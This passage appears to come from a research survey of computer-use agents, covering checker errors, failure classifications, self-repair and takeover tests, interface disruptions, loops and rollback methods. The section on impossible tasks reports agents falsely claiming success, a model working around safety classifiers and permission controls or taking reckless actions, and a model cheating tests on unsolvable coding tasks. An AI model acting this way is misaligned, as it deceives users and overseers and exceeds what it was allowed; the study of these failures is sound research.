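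The researchers judged 23 of the 150 verdicts wrong, or 15.3%, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of the 23, the automatic checker had rejected a valid result. In one of these, the agent correctly listed the book recommendations a user had asked for, but the checker failed it. The other seven involved tasks that nobody could have completed, such as one that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine without a battery. Another five runs remained unclear.

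For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts were wrong. The AI system for checking agents' work described in *VeriCUA* (2026) passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had failed, and the official checker was wrong in about 18 of them.

The exact rate is uncertain, since individual reviewers' estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs that everyone reviewed. Any rate in that range is a problem for research on root causes, because an annotator who accepts a wrong verdict will look for a mistake that the agent never made. Hu and colleagues reduced this risk by having annotators mark every checklist item themselves before looking for a root cause.

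Dong and colleagues attributed 39.3% of the 122 genuine failures they found to problems with checking and feedback, 35.2% to planning and 13.9% to execution. The most common single problem, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. In one run the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Many of the runs came from a collection published in 2025, so current agents may repeat themselves less.

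### Where the classifications disagree

Three further studies each classified failures with their own categories. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 204 failed OSWorld runs, mostly by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026), an AI model labeled failures by GPT-5.4-mini and could give a run several labels. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports on 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4 working only through the screen. No two of the six studies have the same largest category.

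| Study | Failures labelled | Largest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 619 on long desktop tasks | Perception | 36% |
| Bu and colleagues | 518 labels on OSWorld runs | Missing the target | 20% of labels |
| Dong and colleagues | 122 on OSWorld and four web sets | Checking and feedback | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 204 on OSWorld | Reasoning and control | 54% |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld | Misunderstood task, next step or success condition | 83% of failures |
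| *GUI vs. CLI* | 80 through the screen only | Carrying out the workflow | 61% |

Much of the disagreement comes from labeling the same mistakes differently. When an agent keeps clicking a dead button, Hu and colleagues call it a perception problem. Dong and colleagues call it a checking failure if the agent had a workable plan and didn't notice that nothing was happening, and a planning failure if it had no other idea. *GUI vs. CLI* counts self-checking failures under the navigation or workflow problem that accompanied them, so it has no separate category for checking.

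A label such as "failed to check" may also not show what went wrong first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification", a term from the classification that Dong and colleagues adapted. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with made-up information, six with a corrupted handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with faulty instructions. Better checking might have saved all 44 runs, but preventing the original mistakes would have taken different help.

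Estimates of how common execution errors are differ too much for naming differences to explain. Hu and colleagues put them at 19.1% and Dong and colleagues at 13.9%. If Bu and colleagues' labels are sorted into Hu and colleagues' groups, execution accounts for 44% to 53% of them, depending on which group includes unsuitable shortcuts and commands. Bu and colleagues studied a range of older agents, several with around 7 billion parameters, on short tasks, which have fewer records to confuse and less progress to lose track of.

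The same model can make a different mix of mistakes on different tests. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini missed its target in 27.5% of its failures on OSWorld and 70.0% of its failures on WebForge, a set of web tasks. They attribute the difference to web pages crowded with small things to click. Operations hidden in menus or behind shortcuts contributed to 67.1% of the OSWorld failures and 8.0% of the WebForge failures.

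People who share a classification can apply it fairly consistently. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators, working separately, chose the same broad category in 94.6% of runs and the same root-cause step in 85.8%. AI models did much worse: on the runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best automated debugger picked the same root-cause step as the annotators only 29.2% of the time. The two AI reviewers in Dong and colleagues' audit agreed only moderately on the kind of failure, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shares based on AI labels alone, such as those of Choi and colleagues, therefore deserve less weight than shares that people have checked.

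## How often agents notice and repair their own mistakes

A study of failed runs misses most of the mistakes that agents fix, because a run in which the agent fixed every mistake usually succeeds. Measuring how often agents repair their mistakes therefore requires marking each mistake, and whether the agent fixed it, in successful runs as well as failed ones. Duan and colleagues did this for 1,259 runs and found 1,403 mistakes.

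Of those runs, 986 were on OSWorld, by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The other 273 were on Online-Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, by an agent using GPT-5. Nobody planted the mistakes or warned the agents about them. Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labeled each run separately, and three researchers then checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run again together. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have made them less likely to look for mistakes that both models had missed.

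### Repair in ordinary runs

The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 mistakes on the desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). A mistake counts as repaired here if the problem went away, whether or not the agent finished the task. The desktop rate is close to the "half repaired" case in the earlier arithmetic.

It's hard to say whether web mistakes are really harder to repair. All the web runs came from a single agent. Their records also contain no screenshots, so the annotators had to confirm repairs from text about each action and the page element it touched, and they may have missed some.

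The median repair came two steps after the mistake on desktop tasks and three steps after it on web tasks. Agents typically noticed within about one step. In 73.3% of the desktop cases where an agent visibly noticed and repaired a mistake, it made the repair within two steps of noticing it. A few repairs took much longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks.

These medians leave out the 678 mistakes the agents never repaired. That helps explain how a two-step median is consistent with the 17-step median delay that Hu and colleagues found in failed runs. Agents probably fix many mistakes that show at once, and those that stay hidden are more likely to make the run fail.

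In 553 of the 725 repairs, the agent said something was wrong or made a correction plainly aimed at the error. In the other 172, it recovered without showing any sign of having noticed the mistake. Agents therefore noticed at least 39% of all 1,403 mistakes. The true share is higher, because an agent can notice a mistake and fail to repair it.

Agents that had repaired one mistake went on to repair 76.0% of later mistakes of the same kind in the same run, against 47.5% of later mistakes of a different kind. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier repair gives the agent something to reuse. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it. An agent that has recovered from typing in the wrong box has shown it can recover from that kind of mistake in that application, so its repair rate on the next one would be high even if it had learned nothing. A fairer test would compare these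 repairs with first-time repairs of the same kinds of mistake.

Later repairs of the same kind were also quick, and 79.4% took no more steps than the earlier one. This comparison is generous because it counts ties, which are common when the typical repair takes two steps.

### Repaired mistakes and finished tasks

Of the 1,259 runs, 727 contained at least one mistake. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every mistake, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

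Runs in which the agent repaired some of its mistakes did no better than runs in which it repaired none, but partial repair may still have helped. A run needs at least two mistakes to fall into the "some" group and only one to fall into either of the other groups, so more had gone wrong in the "some" runs to begin with. Self-correction can also matter to the person watching. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,201 votes from users comparing 12 agents on the users' own tasks. Correctness counted most, but users also favoured agents that corrected themselves.

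The agents behind the 20.6% figure made mistakes, repaired none of them and still finished, so some mistakes must be harmless, such as a detour that wastes a few steps. The earlier arithmetic assumed that every unrepaired mistake makes the task fail, which is too strict for tasks like these.

It is harder to explain why 40% of the runs failed even though the agent had repaired every mistake the annotators marked. Faulty scoring accounts for about 6 of the 40 percentage points if 15% of recorded failures are really successes, as Dong and colleagues found. Some agents may have run out of steps. The remaining failed runs probably contain mistakes that nobody marked. Annotators can easily spot a mistake when an agent types into the wrong box and says so, but they can miss a figure from the wrong year, just as the agent does. If most of the unmarked mistakes are of this hidden kind, agents rarely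 repair them, and the true desktop repair rate is below 54.8%.

Whether an agent will repair a mistake is partly predictable when the mistake happens. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that sees the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the mistake. On 238 desktop mistakes it had not seen in training, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for an AI model without the special training and about 61% for always guessing "repaired". These predictions give some basis for deciding when to step in and when to let the agent carry on.

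### Handing an agent a mistake

Repair rates from ordinary runs are hard to compare across agents because each agent makes its own mistakes. A careless agent that makes many trivial slips and fixes them could have a higher repair rate than a careful one that makes only subtle errors. A takeover test avoids this problem by choosing the mistake in advance. The agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong, without being warned, and sees the run's history as if it were its own. The takeover depth is the number of steps between the root cause and the handover.

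Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 such cases, from failed OSWorld runs. Experts first corrected any unrelated mistakes before the root cause, so that each case contains a single problem. Each test starts from a saved copy of the computer. A program replays the corrected steps and then the wrong ones, and converts the history into the format the tested agent normally uses. The agent then takes over at a depth of 0, 1, 3 or 5, and may use 50 steps in total, including the replayed ones.

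The researchers measured whether the agent went on to complete the task and whether its first thought after the handover showed that it recognised the error. An AI model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, made the second judgement and agreed with human reviewers on at least 96% of the cases they checked. The table gives results in per cent for six of the agents.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Error awareness |
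|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Completion falls as takeover depth increases. Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because each wrong step moves the computer further from the goal, and because the agent reads a longer history in which the mistake is treated as correct. A deeper takeover also leaves the agent fewer of its 50 steps, but losing five can't explain much of the drop.

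The size of the decline depends on what depth 0 means, which Bu and colleagues describe in two ways. In their account of how they built the cases, the replay always includes the root-cause step, so an agent at depth 0 takes over right after the mistake. In their description of the experiments, depth 0 contains only the correct steps, so the agent takes over before the mistake and has nothing to repair.

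The scores fit the second description better. Qwen3-VL-Plus completes 35.2% of OSWorld tasks from a clean start but 55.1% from depth 0, and OpenCUA-32B goes from 34.1% to 45.5%. Higher scores from depth 0 are expected if the agent inherits only correct work, but harder to explain if it also inherits a mistake that had already ruined another run. This evidence is indirect, because GUI-RobustEval uses a selection of tasks that may differ in difficulty from OSWorld as a whole.

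Measuring from depth 1 avoids the problem because, under both descriptions, the history contains a mistake by then. Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate falls from 46.1% at depth 1 to 33.5% at depth 5, a relative drop of 27%. The relative drop from depth 0 to depth 5 is 39%.

The mistakes in these cases came from 12 agents, not including Qwen3-VL-Plus. Its scores therefore measure how well it repairs other agents' mistakes, which may be easier than repairing its own because it might never have made those mistakes. Converting one agent's history into another's format may also affect some agents more than others. Bu and colleagues consider each agent's trend across depths sound despite the conversion, and that trend is a safer guide than comparing two agents at the same depth.

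### Agents facing their own failures

Hu and colleagues tested agents on their own mistakes. They used the 619 failed runs described earlier, in which six agents attempted long chains of office tasks. They restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause of each failure, and each agent then continued its own runs from those points. As in GUI-RobustEval, experts had first corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes.

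This produced 2,250 starting states, from 602 at depth 0 down to 231 at depth 25. The number shrinks because the researchers dropped a depth if the original run had ended or the error had become explicit before that point. The agent therefore has to work out that something is wrong without an error message in its history, from evidence that an annotator would still call implicit.

The agents had up to 100 more steps and three attempts at each state. A state counted as completed if any attempt met every item on the task's checklist. To measure awareness, an AI judge read only the first three passages of reasoning the agent wrote after the handover.

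The table shows each agent's lowest and highest results across the six depths, in per cent. The clean-start column also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but it covers the shorter tasks from which the researchers built their chains.

| Agent | Clean-start success | Error awareness | Completed after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0 | 16.2–32.3 | 18.9–25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9 | 18.8–44.0 | 0–7.7 |
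| Kimi-K3 | 66.9 | 7.8–18.5 | 7.4–23.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1 | 21.8–32.7 | 2.3–6.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2 | 14.3–25.8 | 0–1.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1 | 14.1–26.1 | 0–0.9 |

No agent completed more than 25.5% of its states at any depth, even with three attempts. GPT 5.5 earned between 55% and 69% of the checklist credit but rarely finished everything.

Part of the large drop from clean-start success comes from the longer tasks, since a typical chain joins three of the short ones. If GPT 5.5 completes 85% of the short tasks and its chances on each are independent, it would complete about 61% of the chains even if it were not given a mistake to repair. The same calculation gives 30% for Kimi-K3.

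The AI judge is also a little stricter than human judges, so the completion rates in the table may be somewhat too low. On 80 tasks attempted by two of the weaker agents, the humans passed 20 and the AI judge passed only 15, all among those 20.

Kimi-K3 noticed a smaller share of its mistakes than OpenCUA-72B did at every depth, although it is far better at completing tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that success from a clean start is a poor guide to error awareness. Another explanation is that the two agents weren't looking at the same mistakes. A strong agent catches its obvious errors during the run, so the errors left in its failed runs are subtle.

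A model that Hu and colleagues trained on other recoveries detected 15% to 25% of the mistakes in Kimi-K3's failures and 38% to 50% of those in EvoCUA-32B's. Because the same model was used for both, the difference must come from the failures themselves.

The results for the strongest agents are based on few cases. Only 69 of the 2,250 states came from GPT 5.5, or about a dozen per depth, while 139 came from Opus 4.8 and 175 from Kimi-K3. One or two cases can change a percentage a lot, so the best and worst figures in each range are less reliable than the overall level.

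### Noticing a mistake and failing to repair it

Claude Opus 4.8 had its highest awareness, 44.0%, at depth 5, but completed none of the tasks at that depth. Noticing a mistake evidently isn't enough to complete a task, and the two GPT 5.1 set-ups in GUI-RobustEval show one reason why.

In one set-up, GPT 5.1 does everything, including working out the exact coordinates of each click. In the other, GPT 5.1 decides what to do, and Jedi-7B, a small model that specialises in locating things on a screen, finds the coordinates. Awareness is almost identical, at 33.9% and 34.6%, as expected when the same model does the reasoning in both. At depth 5, however, GPT 5.1 completed 11.2% of the tasks alone and 29.1% with Jedi-7B.

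Bu and colleagues say that the divided set-up recovers from errors more effectively, even though both set-ups perceive them similarly. Its advantage seems to be more general, because the pair completed between 2.4 and 2.7 times as many tasks at every depth, including depth 0, where there may be no mistake to repair. Jedi-7B probably helps with all screen work, including repairs, since an agent that often misses the button it wants will also miss the undo button.

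GPT 5.5 and EvoCUA-32B had almost the same peak awareness, 32.3% and 32.7%, but after takeover GPT 5.5 completed up to 25.5% of its tasks and EvoCUA-32B at most 6.4%.

Hu and colleagues also compared runs by the same agent. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the inherited error passed 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for runs in which it didn't. Every agent passed more often when it noticed the error, by 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

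One agent's individual runs passed 34.7% of the time when it noticed the error and 31.1% when it didn't. These rates can be compared with each other but not with the completion rates in the table, which use a different standard. The pass rates come from a program that checks the final result, and the completion rates come from an AI judge with a checklist. The program is apparently more lenient, because no agent completed more than 25.5% of its states even when one success in three attempts was enough, and a single run can't succeed more often than the best of three.

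The 3.4-point gap may understate or overstate how much noticing an error helps. The judge reads only three passages of reasoning, so an agent that notices its error in the tenth is counted as not noticing, and if it then succeeds, the gap narrows. But errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix, which would widen the gap even if noticing didn't help.

Most runs failed either way. According to Hu and colleagues, agents that noticed a problem often left the damage in place or repaired only part of it. On a long task there can be a lot to repair. For example, an agent that realises it has read the wrong tax return must open the right one and replace the wrong wage everywhere it entered it.

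Agents that didn't notice a mistake almost always kept building on what they had inherited. This fits the finding in *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) that agents seldom return to an earlier state unprompted.

Agents can also fail to notice mistakes in different ways. In the Sweetgreen case, Kimi-K3 had to recheck an assumption it had made much earlier, while EvoCUA-32B had the evidence on its screen the whole time it waited at the idle terminal. Sending Kimi-K3 back to its sources might have helped, but EvoCUA-32B needed to reinterpret what it saw.

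Hu and colleagues see a trade-off as a mistake gets older. More of its effects become visible, so the agent has more chances to notice that something is wrong. But by depth 25 the screenshot of the original mistake has dropped out of the agent's history, and the agent must infer the mistake from its effects. Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0% while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3% while its completion rate fell from 7.7% to zero.

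The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Completion fell from depth 20 to depth 25 for all four agents that had completed anything at depth 20, but awareness also fell for two of them, Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B. For Opus 4.8, the drop from 7.7% to zero may reflect a single case. The two depths also contain different mistakes, because depth 25 includes only errors that stayed implicit for at least 25 steps.

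### Why one study finds half and another finds a tenth

Duan and colleagues found that the agents they studied repaired more than half of their desktop mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested newer and stronger agents, most of which completed well under a quarter of their tasks after a mistake, and several completed almost none. These lower figures don't show that agents have become worse at recovery, because the first study measured how many mistakes were repaired and the second measured how many tasks were completed after a mistake.

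| | Duan and colleagues | Bu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes included | Every one that annotators marked | Root causes of failed runs | Root causes of failed runs, before the error was explicit |
| Who made them | The agent itself | Mostly other agents | The agent itself |
| Tasks | OSWorld and websites | OSWorld | Chains of about three office tasks |
| What counts as success | The mistake is gone | The task is complete | The task is complete in any of three attempts |
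| Result | 54.8% on desktop, 32.8% on web | 1.3% to 46.1% at depths 1 to 5 | 0% to 25.5% |

The choice of which mistakes to count probably matters most. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and repairs 55 of them as it goes. By Duan and colleagues' method, its repair rate is 55%. Hu and colleagues would exclude those 55, because they define a root cause as an action that the agent did not undo. They test only those of the remaining 45 that ruined a run. If all 45 did, and the agent rescues six of them when it gets another chance, the same agent scores 13%.

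At depth 0, the agent restarts from a state where it has already failed once, with the same history, so it succeeds only if it happens to behave differently. GPT 5.5 succeeded in at least one of three attempts for 20.1% of its states, which suggests that chance plays a real part in whether a mistake becomes fatal.

The standard for success widens the gap further. An agent can repair a mistake and still fail the task for another reason. This happened in 40% of the runs where agents had repaired every mistake the annotators marked. The long chains leave much more work after the repair, so agents have more chances to make a new mistake. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical chain takes 85 to 150 steps even for an efficient agent, so the limit of 100 further steps may also have cut off some agents that were on course to finish.

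GUI-RobustEval falls between the other two. It starts agents from mistakes that had caused a run to fail and requires them to complete the whole task, which lowers the scores. But the tasks are short, and most of the mistakes were not the tested agent's own.

The 54.8% figure is the relevant one when deciding whether to interrupt an agent that has just made a mistake on a short desktop task, though it probably leaves out some hidden mistakes. Hu and colleagues' figures are a better guide for a long run that has been going wrong unnoticed.

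Neither study gives the repair rate $q$ for 300-step tasks. Duan and colleagues counted repaired mistakes only on shorter tasks, while Hu and colleagues used long tasks but counted only the mistakes that agents left unrepaired. Measuring $q$ would require marking every mistake in long runs, including those that agents fixed within a step or two.

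## Failed page loads, interruptions and dead ends

Takeover tests start from an agent's mistake, but an agent can also get stuck without making one. *GUI-Robust* (2025) lists seven problems that came up often in 5,318 recorded sessions of people using websites and desktop programs: clicks that do nothing, unexpected login pages, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block programs), pop-up ads, cookie notices, pages that never finish loading and lost network connections.

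### Wait, reload, dismiss or ask

After most failed page loads and interruptions, the agent only needs to wait, reload or dismiss something, and going back would throw away progress. If a button is broken, a menu or keyboard shortcut may do the same job. If the login has expired, the agent may need a password that only the user can supply, so it should ask.

*PrecogUI* (2026) gives an agent written rules for common faults. If the screen is blank, the agent waits briefly, then goes back once or refreshes, and may finally return to a page known to work, such as the home screen. When a pop-up appears, it avoids buttons like "Claim" or "Start trial" unless the task requires them. Afterwards it checks that nothing still covers the controls it needs.

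Retrying a failed page load is safe when the agent was only reading the page. If the page fails just after the agent has clicked "Place order", the order may have gone through, and a second click could buy everything twice. The agent should check the order history before trying again.

The agent also has to work out whether it caused the problem. In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated accidental clicks and minimised windows during OSWorld tasks. Agents often blamed their own previous action for the change, or focused on whatever menu had opened and lost track of the task.

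When a page fails to load, choosing the right response can be harder than carrying it out. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between web agents and websites that replaced some pages with error messages. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites, an agent using GPT-4o completed 42% of tasks normally, 30% with server errors and 2% with network errors. Its designers had set it up to go to Google when it met an error. When Kara and colleagues told it to refresh the page instead, it completed 41% of tasks with either kind of error.

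The same instruction helped less elsewhere. On WebArena, which uses simulated websites, network errors cut success from 12.4% to 3.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 7.1%. On REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of commercial sites, the agent took three times as many steps with the instruction but still completed only about 4% of tasks. GPT-4o is long out of date, so these results are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail now.

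### Breaking the interface on purpose

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, attempted each task on a clean site and on six altered versions, with a limit of 100 steps. Graduate students did the same tasks and passed every checkpoint in every version. The table shows averages across the eight models.

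| Version of the site | Checkpoints agents passed | Agents' steps | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered page code | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double-click required, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double-click required, no notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

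People seem to have handled the failing clicks by trying again. If 35% of actions fail, a seven-step task should take about 10.8 steps with retries (7/0.65), and people took 10.3. Agents lost about eight points in this version, roughly as many as when buttons moved.

The biggest losses came when a single click only selected an item and opening it took a double-click. People needed less than one extra step to work this out. Agents did poorly even with written instructions on the page, although Claude Opus 4.5 gained ten points from them. Few real websites require double-clicks, so this version is a better test of whether an agent can learn from feedback than of how it would handle everyday problems.

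In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 42 kinds of trouble, including delays, interruptions and fake search bars. Four of their five web agents used GPT-5.5 and the fifth used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at each task, with ten steps per attempt, and a task counted as complete if any attempt succeeded.

All five agents completed fewer tasks when the researchers added problems. The best agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the others lost between 13.8% and 42.9% of their successes. The best agent also strayed furthest from the route it had taken on the clean site, as you'd expect if it looks for another way when the usual one fails.

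Across all the agents, timing problems reduced successes by 35.3% and changes in appearance reduced them by 16.0%. The phone test had only 35 tasks. Two agents each completed 14 of them (40%) normally, but one fell to nine (25.7%) and the other to three (8.6%). The ten-step limit also left little room to wait, reload and try again, so agents with a longer limit might recover more often, though people completed a sample of the same tasks within ten steps.

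Sun and colleagues added nine kinds of disruption to OSWorld tasks and tested older, much weaker models. The best existing agent they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of tasks normally, 10.3% with pop-ups and 10.5% when the computer required a login. Losing the network connection lowered completion only to 22.0%, probably because many OSWorld tasks don't need one. Agents kept working without a connection, or kept trying to get past a login without the password.

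The researchers then trained the agent further and added a second model that inspects the computer before the task begins and requests a reset if something is wrong. The success rate with the login demand rose to 20.2%. The gain depends partly on someone being there to reset the computer. *D-GARA* (2025), which interrupts agents during live Android tasks, also found large drops in performance.

Some on-screen changes appear and disappear between two screenshots, so the agent never sees them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, wrote 149 desktop tasks around such changes. In one, a message reporting a cache error and telling the user to click "Refresh" vanished before the next screenshot, and the agent kept clicking "Login". The best existing agent, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of these tasks, compared with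 25.8% on OSWorld. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the gap can't be attributed to the hidden changes alone.

Liu and colleagues recorded the screen as video and passed the most relevant frames to the same model. This raised its success rate to 17.4%, a gain of only about three tasks. The rate reached 22.1% when they also had GPT-5.4-mini review the run and another model correct the record of past actions, so missing information was only part of the problem.

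### Repetition loops

One retry is often sensible, and on a slow page several may be. Retrying becomes a loop when it no longer produces anything new. *DeLoop* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools, gives a precise definition. Let $a_t$ be the call at step $t$, $o_t$ the result, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in formatting. The signature of a step is

$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t),$$

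and a step is a repeat if the same signature has occurred earlier in the run. If the same call produces a new result, it isn't a repeat, so checking a slow download every minute doesn't count once the progress bar moves.

When an action changes nothing, the model sees the same screenshot as before, plus a record of the failed attempt, so it can easily fall into a loop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), also about tool-using agents, found the same call three or more times in a row in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. It attributes the second model's loops to repeated reasoning, which leads to the same action each time.

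An agent can be stuck in a loop even while the screen keeps changing. In the run where an agent clicked one spot more than 60 times without placing its order, Hu and colleagues report that the window alternated between the cart and the review page from action 40 on. A detector that looked only for clicks with no visible effect would have missed this loop.

*VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes an agent with separate checks for actions that have no effect and screens that keep coming back. If the same action on the same target repeatedly changes nothing, the agent must interact another way, such as by using a keyboard shortcut instead of a menu. If the same screen comes back three times without progress, the agent must change its whole strategy, such as by editing the file with a program instead of through menus. This second check should catch an agent that keeps moving between the cart and the review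 page. A second model also reads the recent steps and can bar the agent from repeating an action.

The detector in *CANDID* (2026) compares each proposed action with the most recent ones before the harness carries it out. Clicks that land close together count as the same, but typed text must match exactly. This rule flags a lot of harmless repetition, such as clicking "Next" through a long list, so a model must confirm that the run is stuck before the system looks for another way forward.

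Counts of repeated actions also need careful interpretation. Bai and colleagues found consecutive identical actions in 58.4% of runs on the clean sites and in 96.0% when agents had to discover the double-click for themselves, with one agent repeating an action 92 times in a row. The share was 83.2% on the sites where clicks and typing failed at random, but repeating a failed action was the right response there, so that figure includes good behaviour as well as loops.

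### When the task can't be done

Sometimes an agent has no other way to complete the task because the file is missing, the account lacks permission or the shop has stopped selling the item. The agent should then stop and explain why. But agents may give up when another way still exists, report success they haven't achieved, or get round the obstacle in a way the user never allowed.

In Kara and colleagues' tests on WebArena, agents that met a network error typically declared the task impossible, though refreshing the page might have been enough. The average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2. *VLAA-GUI* guards against giving up too early by requiring separate evidence that a task is impossible, because repeated failure alone doesn't prove it.

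Developers can also discourage giving up through the agent's instructions. Hu and colleagues told several agents to declare failure only on impossible tasks and never to give up on the first error. The second instruction makes sense when nearly every task is possible, but at a real dead end it could push an agent toward false reports and workarounds. Tests rarely cover this case. For example, only three of Liu and colleagues' 149 tasks were impossible.

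Agents in Bai and colleagues' tests often reported success falsely. They overstated their success even on clean sites, and under the altered click rules they claimed up to 5.3 times as many completed tasks as they had finished. The tasks were all possible, so the agents could have kept looking or reported that they were stuck. A final check of the result can catch such false claims.

Workarounds are harder to catch because the task may still get done. For example, an agent whose login has expired might find a password in one of the user's files and use it. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which covers the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

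Anthropic's monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found such incidents in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). They were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes the behaviour as working around safety classifiers (filters that block risky requests) and broken permission controls.

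That rate is low partly because the model meets no obstacle in most replies. It is also a rate per reply, so the share of long runs with an incident would be higher. If every step took one reply and incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would mean an incident in about 3% of 300-step runs. Neither figure measures how often the model oversteps once it is blocked.

Tests on impossible tasks come closer to answering that. According to All Things How, a technology site, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model tried to cheat the tests on 45% of coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5%. The older Opus 4.6 had the same default rate, but the instruction lowered it only to 37.5%.

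Blocked agents may overstep more often on screen tasks. Anthropic found in misuse tests of Opus 4.6 that its alignment training was "likely less effective in GUI settings", as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Those tests measured whether the model would help with harmful requests, not how it behaves when blocked. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary tasks. With Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness, the share of runs free of unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6% when they added problems to the interface. Some of these problems were misleading buttons and links, so the figure doesn't separate agents that were tricked from any that knowingly overstepped.

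## Returning to an earlier state

An agent can sometimes correct a mistake and continue, for instance by replacing a wrong figure with the right one. In other cases, it has to return the computer to its state before the mistake. Methods for doing this differ in what they require and in how much of the computer's state they restore.

| Way back | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Undo command | An application that keeps a history of its edits | Changes in other programs, and anything already sent |
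| Back button, or reloading an earlier address | A browser, and a page that depends only on its address | Typed text, scroll position and changes on the server |
| Saved snapshot | Control of the whole machine, usually a virtual one | Everything outside that machine |
| Restart and replay | A resettable starting point, and software that responds the same way each time | Changing content, and actions that shouldn't happen twice |
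| The agent's own actions | An agent that knows what changed and how to reverse it | Changes it never noticed |

The undo command is the easiest way to return to an earlier state, but Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-State Governance* that it restores only an application's own memory. If an agent pastes a wrong paragraph into a document and emails the file, undo removes the paragraph from the document but not from the recipient's copy. Undo also reverses the latest edits first, so an agent that notices a mistake ten edits later must either lose those ten edits or fix the mistake by hand.

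The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed, so the web agent in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) resets the site and repeats its earlier actions instead. The agent in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) records the address of every page and reloads the one it wants, which is quicker but restores only what the address determines.

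*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) combines reloading a page with repeating earlier actions. Its agent treats a page as a safe return point only if the page looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it. The agent reloads the nearest such page in a second browser tab, repeats only the scrolling and typing that followed, and compares each page with a stored copy. If something doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

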